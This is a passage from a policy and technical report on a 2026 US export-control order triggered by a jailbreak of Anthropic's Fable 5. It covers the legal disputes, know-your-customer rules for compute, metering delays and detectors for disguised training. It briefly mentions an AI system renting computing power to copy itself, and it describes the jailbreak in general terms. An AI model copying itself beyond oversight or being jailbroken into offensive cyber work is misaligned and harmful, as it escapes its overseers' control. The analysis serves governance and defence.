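Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In return, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had also trained a new classifier (a program that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden) that blocked the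 reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government thus ended up with a check on each request, which a model provider can run without knowing the user's nationality.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

The government worried that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia would misuse the models. Mayer Brown criticises the order's legal reasoning but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave this concern a factual basis. There was also a case for acting quickly, because a jailbreak can spread online within hours, while ordinary rulemaking takes months. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of a model's dangerous abilities.

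Anthropic replied that this jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model.

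Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, describes a more serious finding, that the technique gave access to abilities such as finding previously unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order and so had an interest in playing down the danger, writes that the Amazon researchers produced demonstration exploit code but that Anthropic's tests reproduced the results with less capable models. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

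The comparison with other models is the strongest point against the order. If GPT-5.5 could do the same work, an attacker who lost Fable 5 only had to switch providers. The government could answer this by showing that the jailbreak unlocked something GPT-5.5 lacked, but it has published no such evidence. Four House members, two from each party, asked for that evidence in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard.

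### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick cited two legal powers. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to an expert cited by the Miami Herald, the department had never used this power. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

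Both powers concern exports, re-exports and transfers, so the order assumes that a person who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. That conflicts with BIS's 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing. As Mayer Brown summarises them, remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website after the June order.

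For foreigners inside the United States, the argument depends on the concept of a deemed export, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as an export to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that using Fable 5 does not fit this definition because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release either. The government's case is stronger for any foreign employees at Anthropic who handle the weights themselves.

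According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, in which they send it a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule already leaves out object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. It would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

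Under another theory, which the essay attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, individual answers could be controlled technology. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user instructions for building a controlled item, the answer would be the export. This theory is more plausible, but it would justify blocking only particular answers, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and named no item that they would help anyone build.

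According to the essay, Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for widely disseminated software. This fits poorly with the argument about release, because it is hard to claim that Anthropic has disseminated the model to users who never receive it.

The order's worldwide reach is difficult to defend on the powers cited, because a rule about military intelligence in China and Russia does not obviously justify cutting off a Canadian programmer. The members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control that defines the abilities of concern for all developers, so companies would know in advance which models it covers.

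No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government can therefore issue a similar letter again, and the next provider will have no more legal guidance than Anthropic had when deciding whether to comply.

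### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access as well as exports. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

The US House text of the *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. For the use to qualify, the Commerce Secretary must also determine that it could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. A foreign student in Boston who uses a chip in Texas would meet the first part of this definition, so the bill could reach foreigners inside the country without relying on the concept of a deemed export. The definition clearly fits rented chips, which are already controlled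 items, but whether a hosted model is also a controlled item would remain open.

The definition includes access on a "negligent" basis. The bill does not make clear whose negligence counts, but a provider that never asked who its customers were would have reason to worry. For criminal cases, the bill keeps the existing standard of intent.

Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacked authority over remote access in June, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. That is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt. The Senate sponsors say only that the 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from Senator McCormick's office.

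The Senate has yet to pass the bill. After the House vote it went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and in late June the advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). In July, three other bills on AI chips looked likely to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, which often carries smaller measures into law. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a report reproduced by Senator Banks's office, does not list the Remote Access Security Act among them. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS supports the bill but considers the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

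### Know-your-customer rules for computing

Even with authority over remote access in place, providers would still need a way to identify their customers. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules are meant to meet this need by requiring a company to establish a customer's identity and ownership before providing a service. Banks have worked under such rules for decades.

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed extending know-your-customer checks to AI computing. US cloud companies then did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting it advanced chips. Providers would check customers whose total computing exceeded a threshold, which the government would revise as training methods improved. They would also keep records, look for fraud and report customers that matched high-risk profiles, and the government could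 tell them to refuse service.

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese cloud customers because they expected it to reduce American providers' market share and push China towards its own chips. They preferred to monitor all customers and cut off only the few who raised concern. They also noted that identity checks could hinder an AI system that tried to rent computing power to copy itself, since every customer would have to be a genuine legal entity.

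In January 2021, after Russian-linked hackers broke into US government networks in the SolarWinds attack, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify foreign customers. Work on the rules stalled under President Biden when the industry objected. The executive order of October 2023 revived the effort and extended it to AI training, as Allison and Triolo recount in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024).

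Commerce's proposed rule, published in January 2024, would have required providers and resellers to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and network addresses, and to identify the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the customer). If either learned that a foreign customer was going to train a large model, it would have had to report the expected computing, the start and end dates, and details of the model and the customer's security. The government could also have used "special measures" to make a provider close an account or refuse to open one.

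Supporters expected the burden to be small because very few foreign companies train such models. That reasoning holds for the training reports but much less for the identity checks, because a provider has to ask every customer to find out which ones are foreign. Commerce asked the industry to estimate the cost. Providers already collect basic details about their customers, but Allison and Triolo thought they might need new procedures to collect anything more, such as how a customer trains and tests its models.

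Egan and Heim had argued that their scheme required no sacrifice of privacy, because providers already know how much computing each customer uses. That is true of usage totals, but the 2024 proposal went much further and would have sent the US government details of a foreign company's unreleased model and its history of security breaches. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron about the risk to privacy and trade secrets. Allison and Triolo wrote that European governments, already uneasy about their dependence on American clouds, might resent a power to cut off customers on criteria they could not see. After June 2026, some European lawmakers called such a power a "kill switch", according to Sobhan.

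The hardest objection concerns effectiveness, because much of the information would have come from the customers themselves, and a company willing to hide its owner would also lie about its training plans. Identity checks do make evasion more expensive, since the evader needs forged papers or a front company that survives some scrutiny, and they create records that can support a penalty later. But they would mostly affect sign-up and have little effect on what happens afterwards.

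KYC rules would not have made the June order workable either. A KYC file on Legion LegalTech would have shown an American company in San Jose, and a provider that relied on it would have let the company's Canadian developers through. To block them, the provider would have needed to know the nationality of every employee with access and give each one a separate sign-in.

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule by the end of 2024. Commerce did not issue one by then, and there has been no sign of one since. The proposal's AI training reports also lost their basis when Trump revoked the 2023 order. Narrower duties remain, such as the November rule's due diligence and the conditions that BIS attaches to individual chip licences. In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced a Cloud Security Act that would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to the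 news agency IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting would place little burden on providers, but those that know least about their customers would have the least to report.

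## Logging use and enforcing a limit on it

After tying an account to a customer, a provider has to count what the account uses and act when the count passes a limit. Cloud providers already do much of this for billing, and many let customers set budgets that trigger warnings or cut off spending. These systems are the closest commercial equivalent to a meter for enforcing AI rules. Their documented delays range from a few minutes to about two days, which is short enough to enforce a limit on training that lasts months but too long to stop a dangerous exchange with a chatbot.

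### From the machine to the meter

Suppose a customer starts a rented machine with eight AI chips. The provider's systems record the event, hold the record in a buffer, send it to a central store, add it to the customer's total, compare the total with the limit and, if necessary, act. Each step can introduce a delay or an error.

CloudTrail, the audit log of Amazon Web Services (AWS), records the account, action and time of each event. According to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents*, the time comes from the clock of the server that handled the request. AWS generally synchronises these clocks, but small differences can remain, so the records could show a machine stopping before it started. The log files also don't list events in sequence, according to AWS's *CloudTrail concepts*, so the order of the records doesn't show which event came first.

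A timestamp error of one second hardly affects a count of chip-hours, but larger errors can put use in the wrong period. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, Azure's logging service, Azure Monitor, replaces any timestamp more than two days older than the record's arrival. If a machine loses its connection for three days and then uploads its records, the first day's use will appear to have just happened. This makes the customer's daily figures wrong, although the total is still correct.

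Logging software on a machine usually sends records in batches. Azure's sends them every 30 seconds to two minutes, and a crash can destroy any it hasn't sent. A customer with full control of the machine can also switch the software off. Azure's software sends a "heartbeat" once a minute, so the provider can quickly detect that it has stopped, though a crash or a network fault would look the same. Records from the control plane are safer because the customer's machine doesn't produce them.

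Sending records to the central store can duplicate them. A sender that gets no confirmation typically sends the record again, and the meter needs a unique identifier to discard the second copy. CloudTrail provides one, but when one account uses an encryption key that belongs to another, CloudTrail sends each account a record with a different identifier. A separate shared identifier links the two records, and a meter that ignored it would count the action twice. CloudTrail can also issue later additions to explain why a record was late or wrong, or to report that a service could not log events during an outage. AWS calls such outages "exceptionally rare".

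Usage records are easy to add up by customer when each customer has its own machines. When several customers share a machine, measurements of its chips show how busy the chips were but not which customer was using them. Resellers face a similar problem. A reseller could label each Azure machine with the name of the customer using it, but Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data* notes that labels don't apply to past use and that some resources don't support them. Any use before the labelling would remain under the reseller's name.

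For AI rules, the provider may also have to convert machine time into FLOP. Heim and colleagues describe two methods. A theoretical estimate assumes a utilisation rate for the rented chips. An empirical estimate uses measurements such as the chips' counts of executed instructions, their memory traffic or, less precisely, their power draw.

A provider without telemetry can still use the theoretical method, because assuming 100% utilisation gives an upper bound on the operations a customer has performed. A customer with 1,000 H100s can perform at most about 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations a second, so it needs at least 116 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. If it might be using 8-bit numbers, the minimum is 58 days. Until then, the provider can be sure that the customer has not crossed the threshold on the provider's machines.

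A computer can compare a total with a limit almost instantly, but billing systems may do so only once or a few times a day. Enforcing the limit can also be slow. During an outage in May 2025, the median time for operations such as creating or deleting a machine rose from seconds to minutes, and the time for the slowest operations rose from minutes to hours, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025).

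### How long the data take

Cloud providers publish the delays customers should expect. The figures below come from AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* and its guide to budgets, Microsoft's *Tutorial* on Azure budgets, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, and Google's *Billing*, which covers the Gemini API. The delay for Google Cloud's caps on AI services comes from *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026).

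| System | Documented delay | Effect at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AWS audit log | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed | None, only a record |
| Azure activity log (Microsoft) | 3–20 minutes | None, only a record |
| AWS budget | Updates up to three times a day, typically 8–12 hours apart | Alert, with an optional automatic action |
| Azure budget (Microsoft) | Cost data after 8–24 hours, a check every 24 hours, an email normally within another hour | Alert, with an optional automatic action |
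| Google Cloud billing report | Typically within a day, sometimes longer | None, only a record |
| Google Cloud spending cap (Nambi) | Minutes, for AI services | Blocks new requests |
| Gemini API project cap (Google) | Up to about 10 minutes | Blocks requests |

At the slow end of these ranges, Azure's delays add up to about 49 hours: 24 until the cost data appear, 24 more until the next check, and one for the email. Even then, the amount is an estimate. Microsoft can take 72 hours after a billing period ends to close it, and sometimes longer.

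Audit logs arrive much faster than billing data because each entry only records that something happened. A billing system has to collect usage from many services, which report at different intervals, and work out what each customer owes. A provider that wants to know how many chips a customer is renting can avoid most of this delay by using the control plane's records of machines starting and stopping.

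Google's spending caps are fast because they estimate the cost from list prices and ignore discounts. The exact cost appears later in the billing report. A compute limit could likewise use a quick estimate from the number of rented chips and correct it later for measured utilisation.

Providers may have more current figures internally than the ones they show customers. This is hard to check, because no major provider had published its exact metering procedures when Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024.

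Faults can make the delays much longer. Google Cloud (2022) reported that some customers may not have been able to see recent logs for 20 hours and 41 minutes that April. A provider that relied on those logs to detect forbidden use would have been nearly a day behind.

### Limits that alert and limits that block

By default, an Azure budget sends an email when spending reaches a chosen level but leaves the customer's machines running. Microsoft's *Manage costs with budgets* shows how a customer can add automation that stops optional machines at 80% of the budget and all machines at 100%. An AWS budget can trigger a rule that prevents the account from creating more resources.

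Stopping a machine doesn't always stop the work, because many customers use automatic scaling software that keeps a set number of machines running. If an AWS budget action shuts one down, the scaling software restarts it or launches a replacement. AWS therefore advises customers to add a second action that removes the software's permission to do so. A provider enforcing an AI rule would have to take the same precaution.

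Google Cloud released spending caps as a public preview in July 2026. The caps block use without extra automation. Each one covers one service in one project. When estimated spending reaches the cap, the service rejects new requests but finishes those it has already accepted. The caps apply to the Gemini API, to Google's platform for AI agents and to two services that run customers' code. They do not pause rented machines that are already running, so they would not interrupt a training run on rented chips.

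The customer can also lift such a cap with a click, which makes sense for a tool meant to prevent surprise bills but not for enforcing a rule against the customer. The Gemini API has a limit better suited to enforcement. Google sets a monthly maximum for each billing account, from $250 for new paying customers to $100,000 or more for established ones. It adds up spending across all the account's projects and pauses them all when the total reaches the maximum. A customer can ask for a higher limit but can't switch it off.

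Even Google's limits have gaps. Large batches of requests and long sessions with AI agents can continue past a project's cap, and a prepaid balance can fall below zero before the service stops. If a customer moves a project to a different billing account, the cap stays in place but the spending counted against it resets to zero, which could help someone evade a compute limit.

A cap can also block a customer too early. In a post on Google's developer forum, *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026), a user complained that requests had been refused for about 15 hours while the account page showed spending of only ¥9,089. This is a single complaint, and the page may have been out of date, since Google says its cost graphs can take up to 24 hours to update. Either way, the customer had no current figure to contest the block with.

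### One limit across many servers

Requests to a popular model arrive at many servers, and each server has to decide immediately whether to accept them. A common method is the token bucket. The tokens are units in a counter and have nothing to do with access tokens. A customer's bucket holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens per second. Each request uses up one token, or several if it needs a lot of computing, and the server refuses the request if the bucket doesn't contain enough. In any period of t seconds, a customer whose requests cost one token each can therefore make at most this many:

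B + r × t

If B is 500 and r is 100, a customer that has been idle can send 500 requests at once, but no more than 6,500 in any minute. A cumulative threshold is like a bucket that starts full and never refills.

A limit is harder to enforce across many servers because they must all count usage against the same total. If 200 servers each apply the full limit separately, a customer that spreads its requests evenly can use 200 times as much as the rule allows. *Cloud Control with Distributed Rate Limiting*, by Raghavan, Vishwanath and colleagues, addresses this problem for network traffic by having limiters at different sites exchange information about demand. In one method, each limiter estimates the total demand and discards traffic at random when the total is too high. In another, the sites divide the limit in proportion to their demand.

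A simpler solution is a central counter that every server consults before accepting a request. The count is exact, but every request has to wait for an answer, perhaps a tenth of a second if the counter is on another continent. If the counter fails, none of the servers can check the limit.

Local allowances avoid the wait. Each server can accept a certain number of requests, A, before it has to report them to the central counter. By the time the counter reaches the limit, each of the N servers may have accepted up to A requests that it hasn't reported, so

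overshoot ≤ N × A

With 200 servers and an allowance of 50 requests per server, the customer can exceed its limit by up to 10,000 requests. A smaller allowance reduces the overshoot but makes the servers report more often.

The provider can prevent this overshoot by subtracting each allowance from the customer's remaining total when it gives the allowance to a server. A busy server may then use up its allowance and refuse requests while other servers still hold nearly 10,000 that the customer is entitled to make. For a strict legal limit, refusing some permitted requests is probably better than exceeding the limit, provided the allowances are small.

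### How much a late block costs

When the problem is a slow meter, the size of the overshoot depends on how fast the customer can use the service. If R is the customer's highest rate of use, D is the delay between use and the block, and W is work that the provider has already accepted and allows to finish, then

overshoot ≤ R × D + W

Take a customer training a model on 1,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, with a meter that runs eight hours late. Ignoring W, the overshoot is

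1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 28,800 seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²² FLOP

The customer needs 289 days to reach a 10²⁵ threshold, so an eight-hour delay would produce an overshoot of only about 0.1%, and a 49-hour delay 0.7%. Uncertainty about utilisation is a much bigger source of error.

Larger clusters leave the provider less time to act. With 100,000 of the same chips, a customer reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in 69 hours, so an eight-hour delay allows an overshoot of about 12%, and a 49-hour delay allows 71%. In general, the overshoot as a share of the limit equals the delay divided by the time needed to reach the limit. A provider can compensate by acting early, at about 99.9% of the limit for the customer with 1,000 chips. Google similarly advises customers to set their caps slightly below the most they are willing to spend.

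Delays are more of a problem for models served through an API. If a customer sends 10,000 requests a minute and the meter runs ten minutes late, the customer makes 100,000 requests over the limit. For an ordinary budget, the result is an unexpectedly large bill. If the limit is meant to prevent distillation, the customer has 100,000 more answers to train its own model on.

A provider can reduce this overshoot without a faster meter by limiting the rate of use. If a token bucket held the same customer to 1,000 requests a minute, the ten-minute delay would allow about 10,000 extra requests. Google seems to be combining the two kinds of limit. *Gemini API documentation updates* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Google updated the Gemini documentation to include spend-based rate limits, which depend on a customer's billing history.

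Fast metering is most valuable for limits on API volume and for very large clusters that can reach a cumulative threshold within days. Even an instant meter can't prevent the harm from a single dangerous answer, and metering delays don't matter for a capacity threshold that the provider checks before starting more machines.

### When the meter fails

If the meter stops working, a provider can refuse the requests it cannot check (failing closed) or accept them (failing open). On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud first failed closed and then failed open. According to the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, the fault was in Service Control, which handles authorisation, policy and quotas for all API requests.

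On 12 June, a policy change with blank fields spread to every Google Cloud region within seconds. Quota-checking code that Google had added two weeks earlier could not handle the blanks, so Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world, according to Google's incident report, quoted in Willison (2025). Customers' requests failed for about three hours. Google restored most regions within two hours by bypassing the quota check, according to thenote.app's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues*.

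BTW Media notes that the failure did not directly affect rented machines that were already running. This is unfortunate for AI enforcement because permitted customers could not use Google's APIs, while a forbidden training run that had already started could have continued.

Whether the provider should refuse or allow requests depends on the limit's purpose. If the limit is a cumulative training threshold, the provider should usually let the work continue. Three hours of training on the 1,000 chips in the earlier example uses 4.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.04% of 10²⁵, and the provider can add it to the total later from its rental records. Stopping every large customer for three hours would do much more damage than letting them continue.

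The provider should refuse requests from any customer that the law bars completely. Each server can keep its own copy of the list of barred accounts, so refusals don't have to depend on a central system. If the central system fails, a server may miss the newest additions to the list but can still block every other account on it.

As a compromise, a provider that limits API volume can let each server keep accepting requests during an outage until it has used up a local allowance, and then refuse them. With N servers and an allowance of A each, the overshoot is at most N × A, no matter how long the outage lasts. Customers who send only a few requests might not notice a short outage, while the heaviest users would lose access first. Accepting every request instead would give a determined customer a reason to try to break the meter, for example by flooding it with requests.

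### The volume and cost of logs

Records of which customer rented which machine take up very little space. Telemetry is much larger, because a provider may measure every chip every second. Suppose each measurement takes 200 bytes and the provider has 100,000 chips:

200 bytes × 100,000 chips × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 terabytes a day

At an assumed cost of $1 per gigabyte for processing and storage, this comes to about $1,700 a day. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each, they bring in $4.8 million a day, so the logs cost less than 0.04% of revenue. Real logging prices vary, but they would have to be many times higher before a large provider couldn't afford telemetry.

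More frequent checks also need more computing. Snowflake, which sells cloud data services, lets customers update their budgets every hour, but its *Cost management* (2025) warns that this makes the budgets more expensive to run. For most cumulative thresholds, an hourly check is more than enough.

Storing requests and answers creates harder problems than storing telemetry. If each request and its answer together take up 10 kilobytes, a customer that sends 10,000 requests a minute generates about 144 gigabytes a day. The provider can afford to store this, but it then holds a large collection of confidential text that is a target for thieves. In Europe, the law also limits how long the provider can keep any personal data in the collection.

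Existing retention periods are long enough for many audits. Microsoft keeps Azure cost and usage data for at least seven years, so a regulator could check a customer's usage long after a training run. AWS's *Amazon CloudTrail FAQs* says that CloudTrail files are kept indefinitely by default, but that customers control the retention period and can delete old files. A regulator would therefore need the provider to keep its own copy.

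For telemetry, a provider could store the second-by-second measurements for a few weeks, then keep only hourly averages. Averaging would reduce the 1.7 terabytes a day to about 480 megabytes, but it would also erase the rapid changes in power draw and network traffic that can help distinguish training from inference. The provider would therefore have to classify the workload before discarding the detailed data.

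## Recognising what a workload is without reading it

A usage meter shows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but not whether the chips are training a model or serving one. A compute provider enforcing a rule that covers only training has to infer the type of work from telemetry, a task known as workload classification. In 2026, researchers separated training from other work with 97–98% accuracy, using a few seconds of measurements from single chips and small servers. Their detectors did worse against some kinds of disguised training, and the researchers did not test them in a production cloud.

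### Why training looks different

Language models process text in small pieces called tokens. During inference, the chip performs a forward pass, in which it runs the tokens through the model's layers to compute a prediction. Training begins with the same forward pass and adds two stages. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass and calculates how changing each of the model's weights would affect the error in the prediction. The optimizer update then changes the weights.

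Training therefore takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a customer can't train a model without using the extra energy this requires. That is true for a given amount of text, but the provider doesn't know how much text the customer has processed. A chip that runs at full power for an hour may have trained a model on some number of tokens or run inference on three times as many.

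Measuring how intensively a chip calculates doesn't solve this problem either. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training workloads on an H100 and measured the number of calculations per byte of data moved from memory. For 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range for training. A classifier therefore has to use changes in activity over time.

The optimizer update is the most recognisable part of training, according to *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026). It moves a lot of data and does relatively little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw drops briefly at the end of each training step. During inference, the chip calculates intensively while the model reads a prompt (prefill), much as it does in training. When the model writes its answer one token at a time (decode), the chip spends more of its time fetching weights from memory.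 A service that mostly reads long documents is therefore harder to distinguish from training than one that mostly writes long answers.

Training on many chips also makes power draw rise and fall in a regular cycle. The chips process different data, then exchange their results so that they can all make the same update. Power rises while they calculate and falls while they communicate, typically about once a second, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham describe in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Inference servers constantly add and remove requests, so their power draw usually has no such cycle. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the exchange between chips happens on the cluster's internal network, where outsiders can't observe it. A compute provider often runs that network and could use the traffic as further evidence.

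### Classifying work from simple counters

Once a second, Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters built into Nvidia's chips. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the amount of data sent to and from the rest of the computer.

The software divides the readings into windows, which lasted 30 seconds in the main tests. For each window it calculates 166 features, such as the average power draw, how much it varies, whether it repeats at regular intervals and how quickly memory fills up. A random forest, here a collection of 400 decision trees, then evaluates these features. Each tree sorts the window through a series of yes-or-no questions, and together the trees produce a probability that the window shows training.

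For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari split the task between two forests, one that separates AI from other work and one that separates training from inference. The second ignores the absolute levels of power and memory use, which makes it less dependent on the particular chip and model.

Someone still has to decide how high the probability must be before the provider treats it as a detection. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to set a low threshold, and a cloud provider to set a higher one to avoid flagging legitimate customers.

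The researchers collected 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 in which the researchers tried to disguise it. Another 352 were inference, and the remaining 185 included scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. On runs it had not learned from, the classifier was correct 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work (its false-positive rate). The number of false alerts in a real cloud would also depend on how much permitted work the provider checks.

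Accuracy was almost the same, at 98.15%, with five-second windows. Recognition could therefore take seconds, rather than the ten days assumed in the earlier example of a 90-day training run. A provider could watch for much longer before acting, but this may not help much. Accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% for windows of 15 seconds to two minutes, which suggests that many of the remaining errors are not random noise. For example, a permitted workload that resembles training will probably still resemble it an hour later.

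The classifier remained accurate on unfamiliar GPU models when it had been trained on a variety of chips. Rahman and Tajdari left each model out of the training data in turn, and accuracy on the missing model was at least 99.4%. This is higher than the overall figure, probably because the comparison didn't include disguised runs. A classifier trained on only one consumer chip was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. All nine GPU models came from Nvidia, so the study doesn't show how well the method works on Google's or Amazon's own AI chips.

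### Measuring the power supply directly

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 instead of using the chip's own counters. They measured the current 10 million times a second, for five seconds at a time, and recorded 930 traces of undisguised workloads. These covered 17 openly available language models, each performing inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI workloads.

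The classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have given 55%.

The probe could be much slower. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, accuracy fell by two percentage points, to about 95%. Less frequent readings would take less storage and might also protect customers better. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, so a very detailed power recording could expose trade secrets.

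An independent test gives reason for caution about the 97% figure. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The classifier trained only on genuine traces wrongly flagged 2.4% of prefill, but it completely missed one of the hidden training runs. The classifier also trained on traces of disguised training detected that run but flagged all of the prefill as training. Kimpson used different recording equipment, which may explain some of these failures. Even so, a provider using the second classifier could flag an innocent document-reading service for as long as it ran.

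Kimpson instead tested a detector that learns what the permitted work looks like and flags anything else. On one H200 running a small language model, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. The half-hour of inference produced no false alarms, but with so little data the true rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

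This approach requires the customer to declare every kind of work it will run, and someone has to record an example of each. An alarm means only that the chip is doing something undeclared, and non-AI work kept the detector in alarm 99.8% of the time. The approach would suit an international inspection, or an export licence that lists the permitted workloads, better than an ordinary cloud, where customers change their software whenever they like.

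The detector can also miss hidden training and raise no alarms if the recordings of permitted work are contaminated with training. Kimpson therefore recommends supervising the recordings and regularly checking that the detector still responds to known training.

### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari developed their classifier over five rounds. In each round they devised new ways to disguise training, measured how well these worked, and added the results to the classifier's examples. The classifier completely missed some disguises before it had learned from any disguised training, but it detected a particular disguise every time once it had learned from examples of it.

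The perfect score is of limited use to a provider, because a classifier must be trained on labelled examples of a disguise to recognise it, and the provider won't have any for a new method. The more relevant results come from tests in which Rahman and Tajdari withheld one kind of disguise and trained the classifier on others.

| Disguise | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Already among the classifier's examples | 100% |
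| New, used on several chips at once | 99.6–100% |
| New, average of all 20 kinds | 92.2% |
| New, designed by an evader who had studied an earlier classifier | 43–87% |

The results for several chips are encouraging, since nobody can train a frontier model on one chip. But the study used at most eight chips in a single server, and it tested only four ways of disguising a workload that runs on several chips.

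The last row assumes that the evader has obtained the classifier or a close copy. Detection fell as low as 6% when the evader had studied the exact version in use. A provider should therefore keep its classifier secret and update it often. This conflicts somewhat with Rahman and Tajdari's approach of publishing the classifier so that other researchers can find its weaknesses. It makes sense to test the general method publicly, but each provider could still keep its final version private.

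Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises and recorded 680 more traces. When they withheld one disguise at a time, their classifier detected at least 99% of the training for three of them and 48–88% for the fourth. Adding a rule for detecting the optimizer update raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98%. They tuned the rule to add no false alarms on their genuine traces, so the false-alarm rate in a real cloud could be higher.

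In tests on four models, the disguises also cut training speed by 28–69%. The disguise that was hardest to detect cut it by 34–69%. At those rates, a 90-day training run would take 136 to 293 days on the same chips, and a customer paying by the hour would pay 1.5 to 3.3 times as much.

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such costs make disguise uneconomic for frontier models. That seems right for a company competing on price, but a government-backed developer might accept a 50% increase if it had no legal way to get the chips. But a disguised run also occupies the chips for months longer, giving the provider more time to find other evidence, such as a false company name, before the model is finished.

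### Who controls the readings

All results based on a chip's counters assume that the readings are genuine. In an ordinary cloud, the provider controls the host software that reads the counters, and the customer controls only the programs on its rented machine. A bare-metal customer also controls the host software, so it could report false values.

Monitoring a company that trains models on its own chips is harder still, because the company being checked also runs the monitoring system. Rahman and Tajdari say that the chip would then need a protected way to read its counters and a digital signature on the results, and that someone would have to verify the monitoring software. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that protected readings of this kind do not yet exist.

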